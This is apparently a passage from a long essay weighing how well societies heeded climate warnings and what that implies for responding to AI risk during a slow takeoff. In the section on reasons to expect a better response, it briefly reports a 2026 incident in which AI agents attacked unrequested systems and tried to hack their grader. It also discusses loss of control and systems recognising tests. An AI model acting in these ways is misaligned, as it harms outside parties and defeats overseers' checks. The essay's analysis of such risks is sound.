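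Canada stopped charging households and small businesses for carbon in April 2025, though it kept a carbon price for industry. That November the federal government agreed with Alberta to drop a planned cap on emissions from oil and gas production. New Zealand lifted its ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration in July 2025. Later that year it weakened its 2050 target for cutting methane, most of which comes from livestock, from 24–47% to 14–24%.

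These reversals support the view that the response to climate warnings failed. The United States has emitted more CO2 than any other country, and nearly half a century after the Charney report, a change of president was enough to undo most of its federal climate policy. No American law written mainly to cut emissions nationwide had lasted three years in its original form.

American emissions are nevertheless on course to fall by 1.3% in 2026. So far this is only thin evidence that emissions can keep falling under a hostile government, which would be an unusually good sign of success because the progress would not depend on that government's support. Much of the fall only reverses a spike in coal use in 2025. Wind and solar projects that began construction by July 2026 can also still claim the old subsidies, so companies will be finishing subsidised plants for several more years. A proper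 test will be possible only when most new plants have had no federal help, around the end of the decade. It should compare emissions with what they would have been had the subsidies stayed.

If American emissions do keep falling, that would show that the gains are durable, but not that the warnings caused them. A sceptic like Ted Nordhaus could argue that if clean energy thrives without climate policy, it never needed any. But German and other subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap enough to survive without support. A technology's survival is therefore strong evidence of success only if climate policy helped to bring down its costs, which is truer of solar power than of wind or batteries.

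The gains look much less secure where no cheap substitute exists. Farmers have no cheap way to stop cattle from producing methane, and a household that pays a carbon tax sees the cost on every fuel bill while the benefit goes mostly to other people. New Zealand retreated on farm methane and Canada on the household carbon tax. Both governments still accept the science, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain these retreats.

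## How writers on AI risk have used the climate record

People who expect a slow takeoff often find it reassuring because it leaves time to learn. Developers can study weaker systems before they build dangerous ones, accidents can alert governments, and experts can come to agree on the problem. Paul Christiano made a cautious version of this case in a 2018 essay. Other writers have since looked at earlier dangers to see whether people use such time well.

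In 2020, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna doubted that slow takeoff would be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improved, citing the coronavirus pandemic. Krakovna argued that governments could have learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS, acted on the warning signs in February and agreed early that the problem was serious, but many did none of these things. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but fast enough for a danger that gives years of warning. Shah added that anyone who simply extrapolates from the pandemic should expect partial success with AI, because the response had prevented a large share of the possible deaths. Shah did not accept this kind of extrapolation, but offered the point to people who infer doom from past failures.

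Writers who cite climate change make the same kind of inference as Krakovna. Lack of time is a weaker excuse in their example, because governments had decades to respond.

### Climate change and nuclear restraint

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes ways that humanity could die out because of AI without any one person, company or AI system being the cause. In one story, every company's board wishes the other companies would stop, but the boards cannot reach an agreement.

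Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, replied in the comments that governments could impose the bargain. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its main allies and China had about two-fifths of the world economy, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats. Shulman argued that if AI advisers were honest enough to tell leaders that unchecked competition would kill them, the leaders would have the kind of motive that has kept nuclear powers from destroying one another. Timely climate policy, by contrast, requires altruism towards the whole world.

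Shulman assumes that climate policy has fallen well short and blames weak motives. The emissions figures fit that explanation. China, the United States, the EU and Japan produce more than half of the world's fossil CO2, so a handful of governments could have agreed to cut most of it, but they made no such deal.

Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to the bottom on safety this century until humanity died out. Another commenter imagined leaders handing military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believed were competent. Shulman thought systems powerful enough to be given that authority should also be able to forecast the disaster.

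A better objection is that leaders may not believe the warning in time. In *People will try to make ASI*, the pessimist Alice points out that everyone understands bombs, whereas the danger from a machine smarter than people is unintuitive. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to believe their systems are safe. Alice expects governments to treat signs of danger as a reason to speed up, so that a rival does not get powerful AI first.

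Sammy Martin, a writer on AI risk, told Shulman that they had independently drawn the same contrast, with nuclear restraint as the hopeful comparison and climate policy as the gloomy one. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (SammyDMartin and Clarke, 2021) introduced two posts on ways AI might take control. Martin considers it unrealistic that people would deploy transformative AI after a series of worsening accidents, and compares this to an alternate history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war as soon as they had them. Martin also takes the many nuclear near misses as a sign that something strongly pushes people away from the worst outcome.

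Alice draws the opposite lesson from the near misses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided, partly on instinct, that a satellite report of five American missiles was a false alarm. Alice cites about twenty more incidents and thinks many could have ended in war if an operator had been in a different mood.

If each of 21 near misses had an independent 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all of them was 11%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 81%. The long run of escapes therefore suggests that a typical incident was less dangerous than it looked, which favours Martin's view. But even a 1% chance each time adds up to about a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, which few people would consider safe.

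### The small-steps argument

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that slow takeoff may lead researchers to take each small step without carefully checking its risks, because a danger that builds up gradually has no obvious moment of decision. Physicists had such a moment before the first atomic bomb test, when they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Others later checked whether a particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could cause a catastrophe. As AI gradually improves without disaster, people may also come to dismiss the remaining concerns as alarmist.

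The contributor classes climate change as a gradual danger and considers pollution control mostly a failure, despite successes such as the reduction of acid rain.

Coal power illustrates the argument. A large coal plant that runs for forty years emits roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of CO2, which adds about 0.0001°C of warming at the IPCC's best estimate. Hardly any official would refuse a permit over that, but thousands of such plants have together warmed the planet measurably. With AI, each step might instead carry a small chance of catastrophe. If a hundred steps each carry an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

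The same contributor accepts that small steps also have advantages. Engineers can more easily understand a system that differs only slightly from the last one, and are more likely to catch a problem before it grows. The contributor concludes that slow takeoff is probably safer on the whole, provided institutions are competent enough to use the time.

Climate policy suggests another answer, which is to limit the total. The EU's carbon market caps the combined emissions of the plants it covers, so nobody has to decide whether any one plant is dangerous. But governments took until 2005 to set this up. It also works only because anyone can measure CO2 and a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from an AI system.

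### Solar power as a model for safer AI

Steve Newman, a programmer who helped create what became Google Docs, argues for optimism in his 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. He says climate change once looked as hopeless as AI risk does now. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay came out, and the obvious remedy was to use far less energy. Inventors then made better remedies affordable, while campaigners and policy groups spent decades winning over the public and politicians.

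Newman therefore advises people who worry about AI to spend the early years preparing, by building organisations, earning politicians' trust and looking for small victories. If engineers found a reliable way to watermark AI-generated content, for example, governments could require it, and people would get used to the idea of regulating AI.

This is an optimistic version of the partial-success reading. Newman cites a projection of 2.1–2.4°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, but Climate Action Tracker's figure that year was 2.7°C. Newman also expected progress to start showing in total emissions soon, and three years later they are nearly flat. The essay's main example of what patient organising can achieve is the Inflation Reduction Act, whose clean energy subsidies Congress mostly ended or shortened in 2025. Newman thinks carbon markets often have too many loopholes to do much good,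 although evidence from French manufacturers suggests the European one worked.

Newman raises the best objection to the comparison. Clean energy can now be cheaper than fossil fuels, which persuades even people who don't care about the climate, but safe AI is unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI. Newman suggests that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model in this respect, and concedes that delaying an apocalypse by a few years would not count as success. But Newman also expects safety measures to cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system.

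A commenter on the essay disputes its account of who deserves credit. The commenter considers the climate movement mostly a bad example, full of failed predictions of doom, and attributes the real achievements to officials who quietly approved solar subsidies and then left the market alone. Subsidies and competition have done a lot to make solar power cheap, but the most important subsidy came from a German coalition that included the Green party, which had grown out of the kind of visible campaigning the commenter dismisses.

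In a dispute on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could steer the industry towards a fundamentally safer kind of AI, because such AI would be hard to make competitive. Another member agreed and extended the doubt to renewable energy. The member argued that people who try to replace a harmful technology with a safer but less competitive one overestimate their influence. Plastic billiard balls, for example, saved elephants from ivory hunters mainly because plastic was cheaper.

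Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that steering had worked quite well for energy, since solar and wind power had greatly reduced fossil fuel use and batteries would help them replace much of the rest. He cited a figure of about 40% for renewables in the EU. The sceptic answered that this figure was for electricity and that solar supplied only about 2% of the world's energy.

Both were partly right about the numbers, because solar power has a small share of all energy but is growing very fast. The sceptic was wrong to say that wind power would probably never compete without large subsidies, since new onshore wind farms now produce electricity even more cheaply than new solar plants. But the sceptic was right that the lesson depends on how much deliberate policy sped up progress. The sceptic guessed that policy had only a small effect, which is plausible for batteries but not for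 solar power.

### Industry, crises and political will

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids in a 2022 book chapter by Seth Baum and three colleagues. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, GCRI's summary of the chapter, says that even an extremely severe danger may not move people to act, and that success often requires support from people who stand to lose by it. Baum and colleagues warn that AI companies could follow the fossil fuel industry in playing down the harm they cause. This is close to the view that the response to climate warnings failed and that industry deserves much of the blame.

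Leaders of AI companies have often talked openly about the danger of AI. In *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, a 2023 interview in The Guardian, Demis Hassabis, then running Google's AI unit DeepMind, said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and could not afford the same delay with AI. He sounded gloomier in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), where he said of international rules for AI, "Just look at climate," and added that cooperation seemed to be declining.

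Hassabis was right that the response to climate change was delayed. But much of the recent progress came from national policies and cheaper technology, despite weak international cooperation. This is somewhat reassuring about AI only if countries can make useful progress on safety separately. Hassabis was also developing AI while warning about it, which shows that an industry can be candid about risks and still have an incentive to press ahead.

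People who have worked on climate and energy took up the comparison in 2026. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written for Resources by a researcher on the energy transition, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its worst dangers could arrive within years. The researcher borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies strong action, but notes that good climate policies such as carbon prices are "gathering dust" in Washington and fears that AI policy will too.

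That judgement is fair for the US federal government but not for the world, because the EU and Britain reduced emissions by putting a price on carbon.

A climate campaigner gives a more mixed account in *Notes from the other existential risk*, also from 2026. The campaigner argues that disasters do not bring about action on their own. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 did not lead to a response in proportion to the problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, the campaigner says that rapid change also needs a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. AI safety has plenty of ideas but no broad movement. Commentators soon pointed out that a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was a test with the safeguards switched off. The campaigner expects attention to the incident to fade, as it does after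 floods.

If the campaigner is right, optimists cannot rely on small AI catastrophes to prevent large ones. The oil shocks of the 1970s are a partial exception in the climate record, because they quickly changed energy policy in several countries. Those crises hurt the countries that had to act, and using less oil directly reduced the harm. A flood in Pakistan gives a government elsewhere much less reason to close its coal plants.

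The campaigner also regrets treating China as a saboteur. China resisted binding targets for years but now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. The campaigner thinks this is a large part of why researchers dropped the worst warming scenarios. But RCP8.5, one of those scenarios, was never the most likely outcome, so China's factories deserve less credit than this implies. Still, the example is evidence against assuming that a rival will never contribute.

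The campaigner also argues that climate activists were wrong to regard adaptation (measures to cope with warming) as surrender. AI safety advocates might make the same mistake if they work only on preventing dangerous systems and neglect ways to live with them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI* likewise treats coping as a response alongside prevention. Adaptation is sensible for fraud, job losses or cyberattacks, but it does nothing for people who have already died or lost control, so it addresses only part of the slow-takeoff argument.

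Writers also disagree about what the climate response lacked. The blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that a lack of political will holds both fields back more than a lack of technical solutions. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who no longer thinks that controlling AI requires a fundamental insight. But Newman argues that technical progress makes political progress possible. Newman's argument better fits the early decades of climate change. In 1980 solar panels were so expensive that even a determined government could not have run a country on them. Political will matters more once the alternatives are cheap, although in the 2000s it also helped to make them cheap.

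The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, makes the most generous comparison, describing an "extraordinary global response" to climate change over forty years that includes the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. The Centre grants that this response is not enough, but says it is far larger than the response to loss of control over AI. The comparison measures effort and institutions, and emissions rose for most of those forty years even as both grew. Still, it undercuts Alice's remark that humanity is "not trying too hard" on climate change, as does the amount that German electricity customers paid for early solar panels.

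### How seldom anyone examines the record

Most of these writers assert a verdict on the climate response in passing. Shulman, Martin, Alice and Hassabis each give it only a sentence or two, with no figures. Their verdicts lean towards failure, but none of them distinguishes the slow start before 1988 from the rising emissions under the treaties or the cheap solar power that came later. Writers with climate experience know the history better, but they mostly use it to give advice about campaigning and regulation, and rarely to test whether societies waste long warnings.

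Published research on AI risk has made little use of the climate record. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the history of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for lessons about AI, but did not include climate change. Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology often enough that a 2025 paper, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is devoted to the comparison.

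*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, credits climate governance with "notable successes", but its example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Clear science, available substitutes and payments to poorer countries helped the protocol succeed, and it limited warming only as a side effect. It shows that governments can cooperate against a global danger, but it is not evidence of how they responded to climate warnings.

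The closest match to the slow-takeoff debate is a journal article in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* in which two law professors, Wiener and Rowell (2025), draw lessons from climate policy.

The debate mostly lacks estimates of what would have happened without efforts to address climate change. Newman comes close to giving one in a footnote, writing that the outcome on climate change and several other problems has been much better than anyone could have expected without effort. That is probably true, but Newman does not estimate how much better. The sceptic in the LessWrong dispute asked for explicit proof that subsidies had made a large difference, then relied on a prior belief that they had not. Hoppe's estimate of how much policy had reduced emissions would have given Newman and the sceptic a firmer basis for argument.

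## Which reading the slow-takeoff argument can use

Premise 4 of the slow-takeoff argument holds that societies given a long warning do not correct course in time. The two readings of the climate record support different versions of it:

- On the failure reading, societies given a long warning do not correct course.
- On the partial-success reading, they correct course decades late and remove part of the harm.

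If the first version is true, the argument needs little further support, because any danger that people can avoid only by costly joint action will arrive more or less in full, however gradually it approaches. The second version doesn't support such a general conclusion. The argument would then also depend on whether removing part of the danger prevents part of the harm, and whether there is time for a late response.

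### Partial correction and the shape of the harm

Suppose a hazard would reach 90 units if nobody acted, and a response lowers it to 60. If the harm is proportional to the hazard, the response prevents a third of it. If the harm instead happens all at once when the hazard passes a threshold, the response prevents none of it with a threshold of 50 and all of it with a threshold of 70.

Usually nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 90, the response has a one-in-three chance of preventing all the harm, on average as good as preventing a third of it for certain. The response looks much worse if people don't know even the threshold's order of magnitude. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, so that the threshold is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, the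 response lowers the chance of passing it only from 65% to 59%.

The result is different for a long series of small risks, where removing a third of each risk lowers the total chance of catastrophe by less than a third. With a hundred independent steps that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total falls from 63% to 49%. If each step carries a 5% chance, the total falls only from 99% to 97%.

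Climate change causes both proportional and threshold harms. Each tenth of a degree avoided makes heatwaves less severe, but a coral reef that dies at 1.5°C gains nothing when projected warming falls from 3.5°C to 2.8°C. AI could also cause both. Fraud, cyberattacks and job losses are proportional harms, so preventing a third of them is worth a lot. Losing control of AI systems looks more like a threshold harm, because systems that people cannot switch off could block any later correction.

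People who want to slow AI down disagree about what it would take to avoid disaster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices, unlike a roll of the dice, and that the right choices can make it very small. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop.

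The comparison is partly compatible with Amodei's view. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90 km/h. The slower driver survives if they see the edge in time to stop. People who find slow takeoff reassuring are in effect assuming that the danger will become visible early enough to act on.

### How long correction took

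The table below counts years from both the Charney report and the Toronto conference, because Charney's panel did not recommend emissions cuts and the conference did.

| Milestone | Year | Years since 1979 | Years since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First climate treaty, with voluntary aims | 1992 | 13 | 4 |
| Governments agree binding targets | 1997 | 18 | 9 |
| Binding targets come into force | 2005 | 26 | 17 |
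| Average new solar plant undercuts new fossil plants | about 2020 | 41 | 32 |
| Projected warming falls below 3°C | about 2021 | 42 | 33 |
| Confirmed peak in global emissions | not yet | over 47 | over 38 |

A slow takeoff can be over in four or five years. Counting from 1988, governments reached only the first milestone in that time.

AI is also changing much faster than emissions did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best systems managed about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public systems had reached up to 27 hours on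 a newer, harder set of tasks. If the doubling continues, they will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, in about September 2028.

At that pace, AI time horizons would double thirteen times in four years. Fossil CO2 emissions grew by only a few per cent in the four years between the Toronto conference and the 1992 convention, so the diplomats finished with almost the same problem they had started with. Diplomats who spent four years on an AI treaty would be writing rules for systems very different from the ones that had alarmed them. Time horizons measure ability rather than danger, and the trend may not last four years, but a slower trend would still pose the same difficulty.

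In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

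A larger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap amounts to about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the real delay could be longer. Even a delay of several years would leave much less time to respond to AI than climate change has allowed.

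Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the change. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

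A takeoff that fast would make the climate record irrelevant, because the slow-takeoff argument assumes years of warning. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do AI research without human help, and only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments, for example, may keep takeoff slow enough for the climate comparison to apply.

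The table also overstates how long a response to AI would have to take. Much of the time between 1988 and 2021 went into making solar panels cheap and replacing power stations that last for forty years, whereas an AI company can postpone a training run by deciding to. The diplomatic milestones are a fairer comparison because nobody had to build anything to reach them, and they still took four to seventeen years from 1988. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

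### Reasons to expect a better response to AI

Very few companies can build the most advanced AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump gathered the leaders of the main American ones at one table, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A meeting of six companies could not have settled much about CO2, because it comes from over a billion vehicles and thousands of power stations. But a small number of parties does not guarantee a deal, as the few largest emitters of CO2 have shown, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord.

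People also find out about AI's faults sooner, because an AI system can misbehave on the day someone runs it, whereas the ocean delays warming by decades. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down, this incident and AI's growing part in building its successors. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

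The White House accord asks companies to make sure their AI does not break into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this wording to a run of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A visible failure therefore affected what companies promised within months rather than decades.

But early signs help only if someone acts on them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's AI began hacking outside systems. Outsiders can also see less of AI development than of the climate, where anyone can check the temperature record. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. And tests on today's systems may not reveal how a more capable system would behave,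 especially if that system can recognise a test.

The people who build AI would also share in any catastrophe it caused, whereas the people who emit the most CO2 are often the least exposed to the damage. Many of the people building AI are worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon improve faster than people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it down.

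Fear has not stopped the companies. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The obstacle, according to the employees' statement, is intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

### Reasons to expect a worse one

That pressure is stronger than anything in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays for the cuts but still makes the world slightly safer, whereas an AI company that stops alone may believe it is making the world more dangerous, because a less careful rival takes the lead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome when AI development goes quickly, but only a 60%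 chance when a rival does the work. Such a company has good reason not to stop alone.

Suppose the rival believes the same about itself, and both companies think that slowing down together would raise the chance to 95%. Both want the joint slowdown, but without an agreement each races. They cannot both be the more careful company, so at least one is making the outcome worse while believing it is helping.

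Alarm can speed up such a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the US Congress passed a large education bill within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans responded far more quickly than governments have responded to climate change, but they did so by trying to overtake the Soviet Union. A frightening AI system built in China might have a similar effect in Washington.

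AI also has no equivalent of cheap solar power, which attracted governments and companies that had no interest in the climate. The closest thing is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies adopt one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages other companies to do the same.

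Customers will pay for AI that follows instructions and does not attack strangers' computers, so some kinds of safety should spread for commercial reasons. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against dangers that appear only in more powerful systems, and the slow-takeoff argument is mainly about those dangers.

The last difference is that climate policy has had many second chances. The Copenhagen talks collapsed in 2009, and governments reached the Paris Agreement six years later. Countries that had neglected solar power in the 1980s could still subsidise it in the 2000s. Each delay caused lasting damage, but none took away people's ability to act later. Losing control of AI would take it away, so governments that improve their response mainly by trying again might not get a second attempt.

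### The response to AI warnings so far

People can also look directly at how companies and governments have responded to warnings about AI. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because AI was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of more powerful systems. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

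The leading American AI companies made their first joint promises within months of the call for a pause, while the 1992 climate convention came four years after the Toronto conference. In July 2023 several of the companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Under the White House accord of 2026, each signatory is to set up internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. Like the climate convention, the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Some binding rules arrived faster than they did for the climate, since the EU adopted an AI law in 2024 and California passed a narrower one in 2025. But none of these measures limits how quickly companies can make AI more powerful.

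In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

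The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

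*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A waiting period causes a longer delay than a single late training run because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. The total delay is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The last column compares each delay with the one to two years Amodei hopes for.

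| Measure | Status | Estimated delay | Share of one to two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | under way at Anthropic | 2–3 days | under 1% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | an experiment at Anthropic | 37 days | 5–10% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | a proposal for legislation | 126 days | 17–35% |

The waiting periods would have to last throughout takeoff to have these effects, and a rival that did not follow them could take the lead. All three figures come from one model with wide uncertainty. Lifland's own estimates for the 14-day wait are about two weeks before AI matches the best human AI researchers and four weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work.

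The delay has benefits beyond the extra days. Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to protect its AI from theft, and better security would outlast the delay. Lifland also values the waiting period as practice for stricter measures. Under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asks whether the delay is just a natural gap between training runs. Another replies that faking a delay so publicly would invite an insider to expose it. Häggström is unimpressed and now says that Amodei is offering to slow the car from 90 km/h to 85. By the braking formula, that shortens the stopping distance by about a tenth.

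Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of the lead one company can give up without losing its position, but a tiny part of the time Amodei thinks would make AI much safer. American companies could slow down for longer if they cooperated, but Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that used up this whole lead would last a year at most.

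Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably requires a deal with China. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes seeking cooperation with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the early response has made almost no progress on the hardest step, which is reaching a deal with China.

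### How much one case can show

The climate record is a single case, and a simple rule from probability theory gives a sense of how little that proves. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often societies waste long warnings, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases with *f* failures, the chance that the next case is also a failure is

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of failure is 1/2 before any cases are counted. Counting climate change as a plain failure raises it to 2/3. Adding the ozone treaty as a success brings it back to 1/2, and so does counting climate change alone as half a failure. The rule treats all cases as equally relevant, which they are not, and people tend to choose cases that suit their argument. Even for someone who fully accepts the failure reading, one case does not justify near-certainty that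 the response to AI will fail.

Direct evidence about AI concerns the actual danger, companies and rivals, but it covers only a few years. Someone judging the climate response in 1983 would have found a committee asking for more research, while someone judging it in 1992 would have seen more than 150 governments sign a treaty and might have expected emissions to fall soon. Neither could have foreseen that German subsidies would help make solar power cheap around the world.

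The events of 2026 are the better guide to how far companies will slow down while they are racing, and so far they have slowed by only days or weeks. The climate record tells us more about what happens to promises over time, since nobody has yet had to keep a promise about AI for ten years. Congress ended or shortened most of America's clean energy subsidies within three years of passing them, while the EU's carbon market has lasted for more than twenty.

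### The best use of each reading

A pessimist who prefers the failure reading will find the best evidence in the years from 1988 to 2015, when annual fossil emissions rose by more than half even though governments accepted in principle that emissions should fall. The claim that societies do not correct course is harder to defend for the period since 2015, because policies and technologies have lowered projected warming.

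An optimist can accept that the response to climate warnings failed but deny that the response to AI would fail for the same reasons. On this view, the climate response failed because the damage appeared slowly and fell mostly on people other than those causing it, and because a large industry stood to lose from any remedy. The optimist argues that AI's faults appear quickly and that AI endangers its own makers. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weaker for a catastrophe that a few companies might cause while racing, because AI companies also stand to lose a great deal by slowing down.

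The partial-success reading is more useful to the optimist because it offers an example of progress without a universal agreement. Germany and a few other countries paid to make solar power cheap, and everyone else could then use it. A few companies or governments could likewise pay for alignment research and publish the results. If Amodei is right that one or two years of such work would make a large difference, AI safety needs far less time than the energy transition did. The argument depends mostly on whether he is right. Lifland's group doubts that two years would be enough, and rivals would still have to use the results.

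The pessimist can also accept the partial-success reading, which gives the slow-takeoff argument its most defensible form. On this version, the warnings did some good, but it came decades late, depended on a cheap substitute and second chances, and removed only part of the harm. A slow takeoff might last five years, safe AI has no comparable price advantage, and losing control could be all-or-nothing. Premise 4 then becomes a claim that societies correct course too slowly and too incompletely for this danger.

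The revised premise does not depend on the climate response having failed, so a defender can accept that projected warming has fallen. But the defender has to show that the danger from AI has a threshold, that partial measures would leave the world beyond it, and that takeoff will be too short for a second attempt. These claims need evidence about AI, because the history of climate policy cannot establish any of them.
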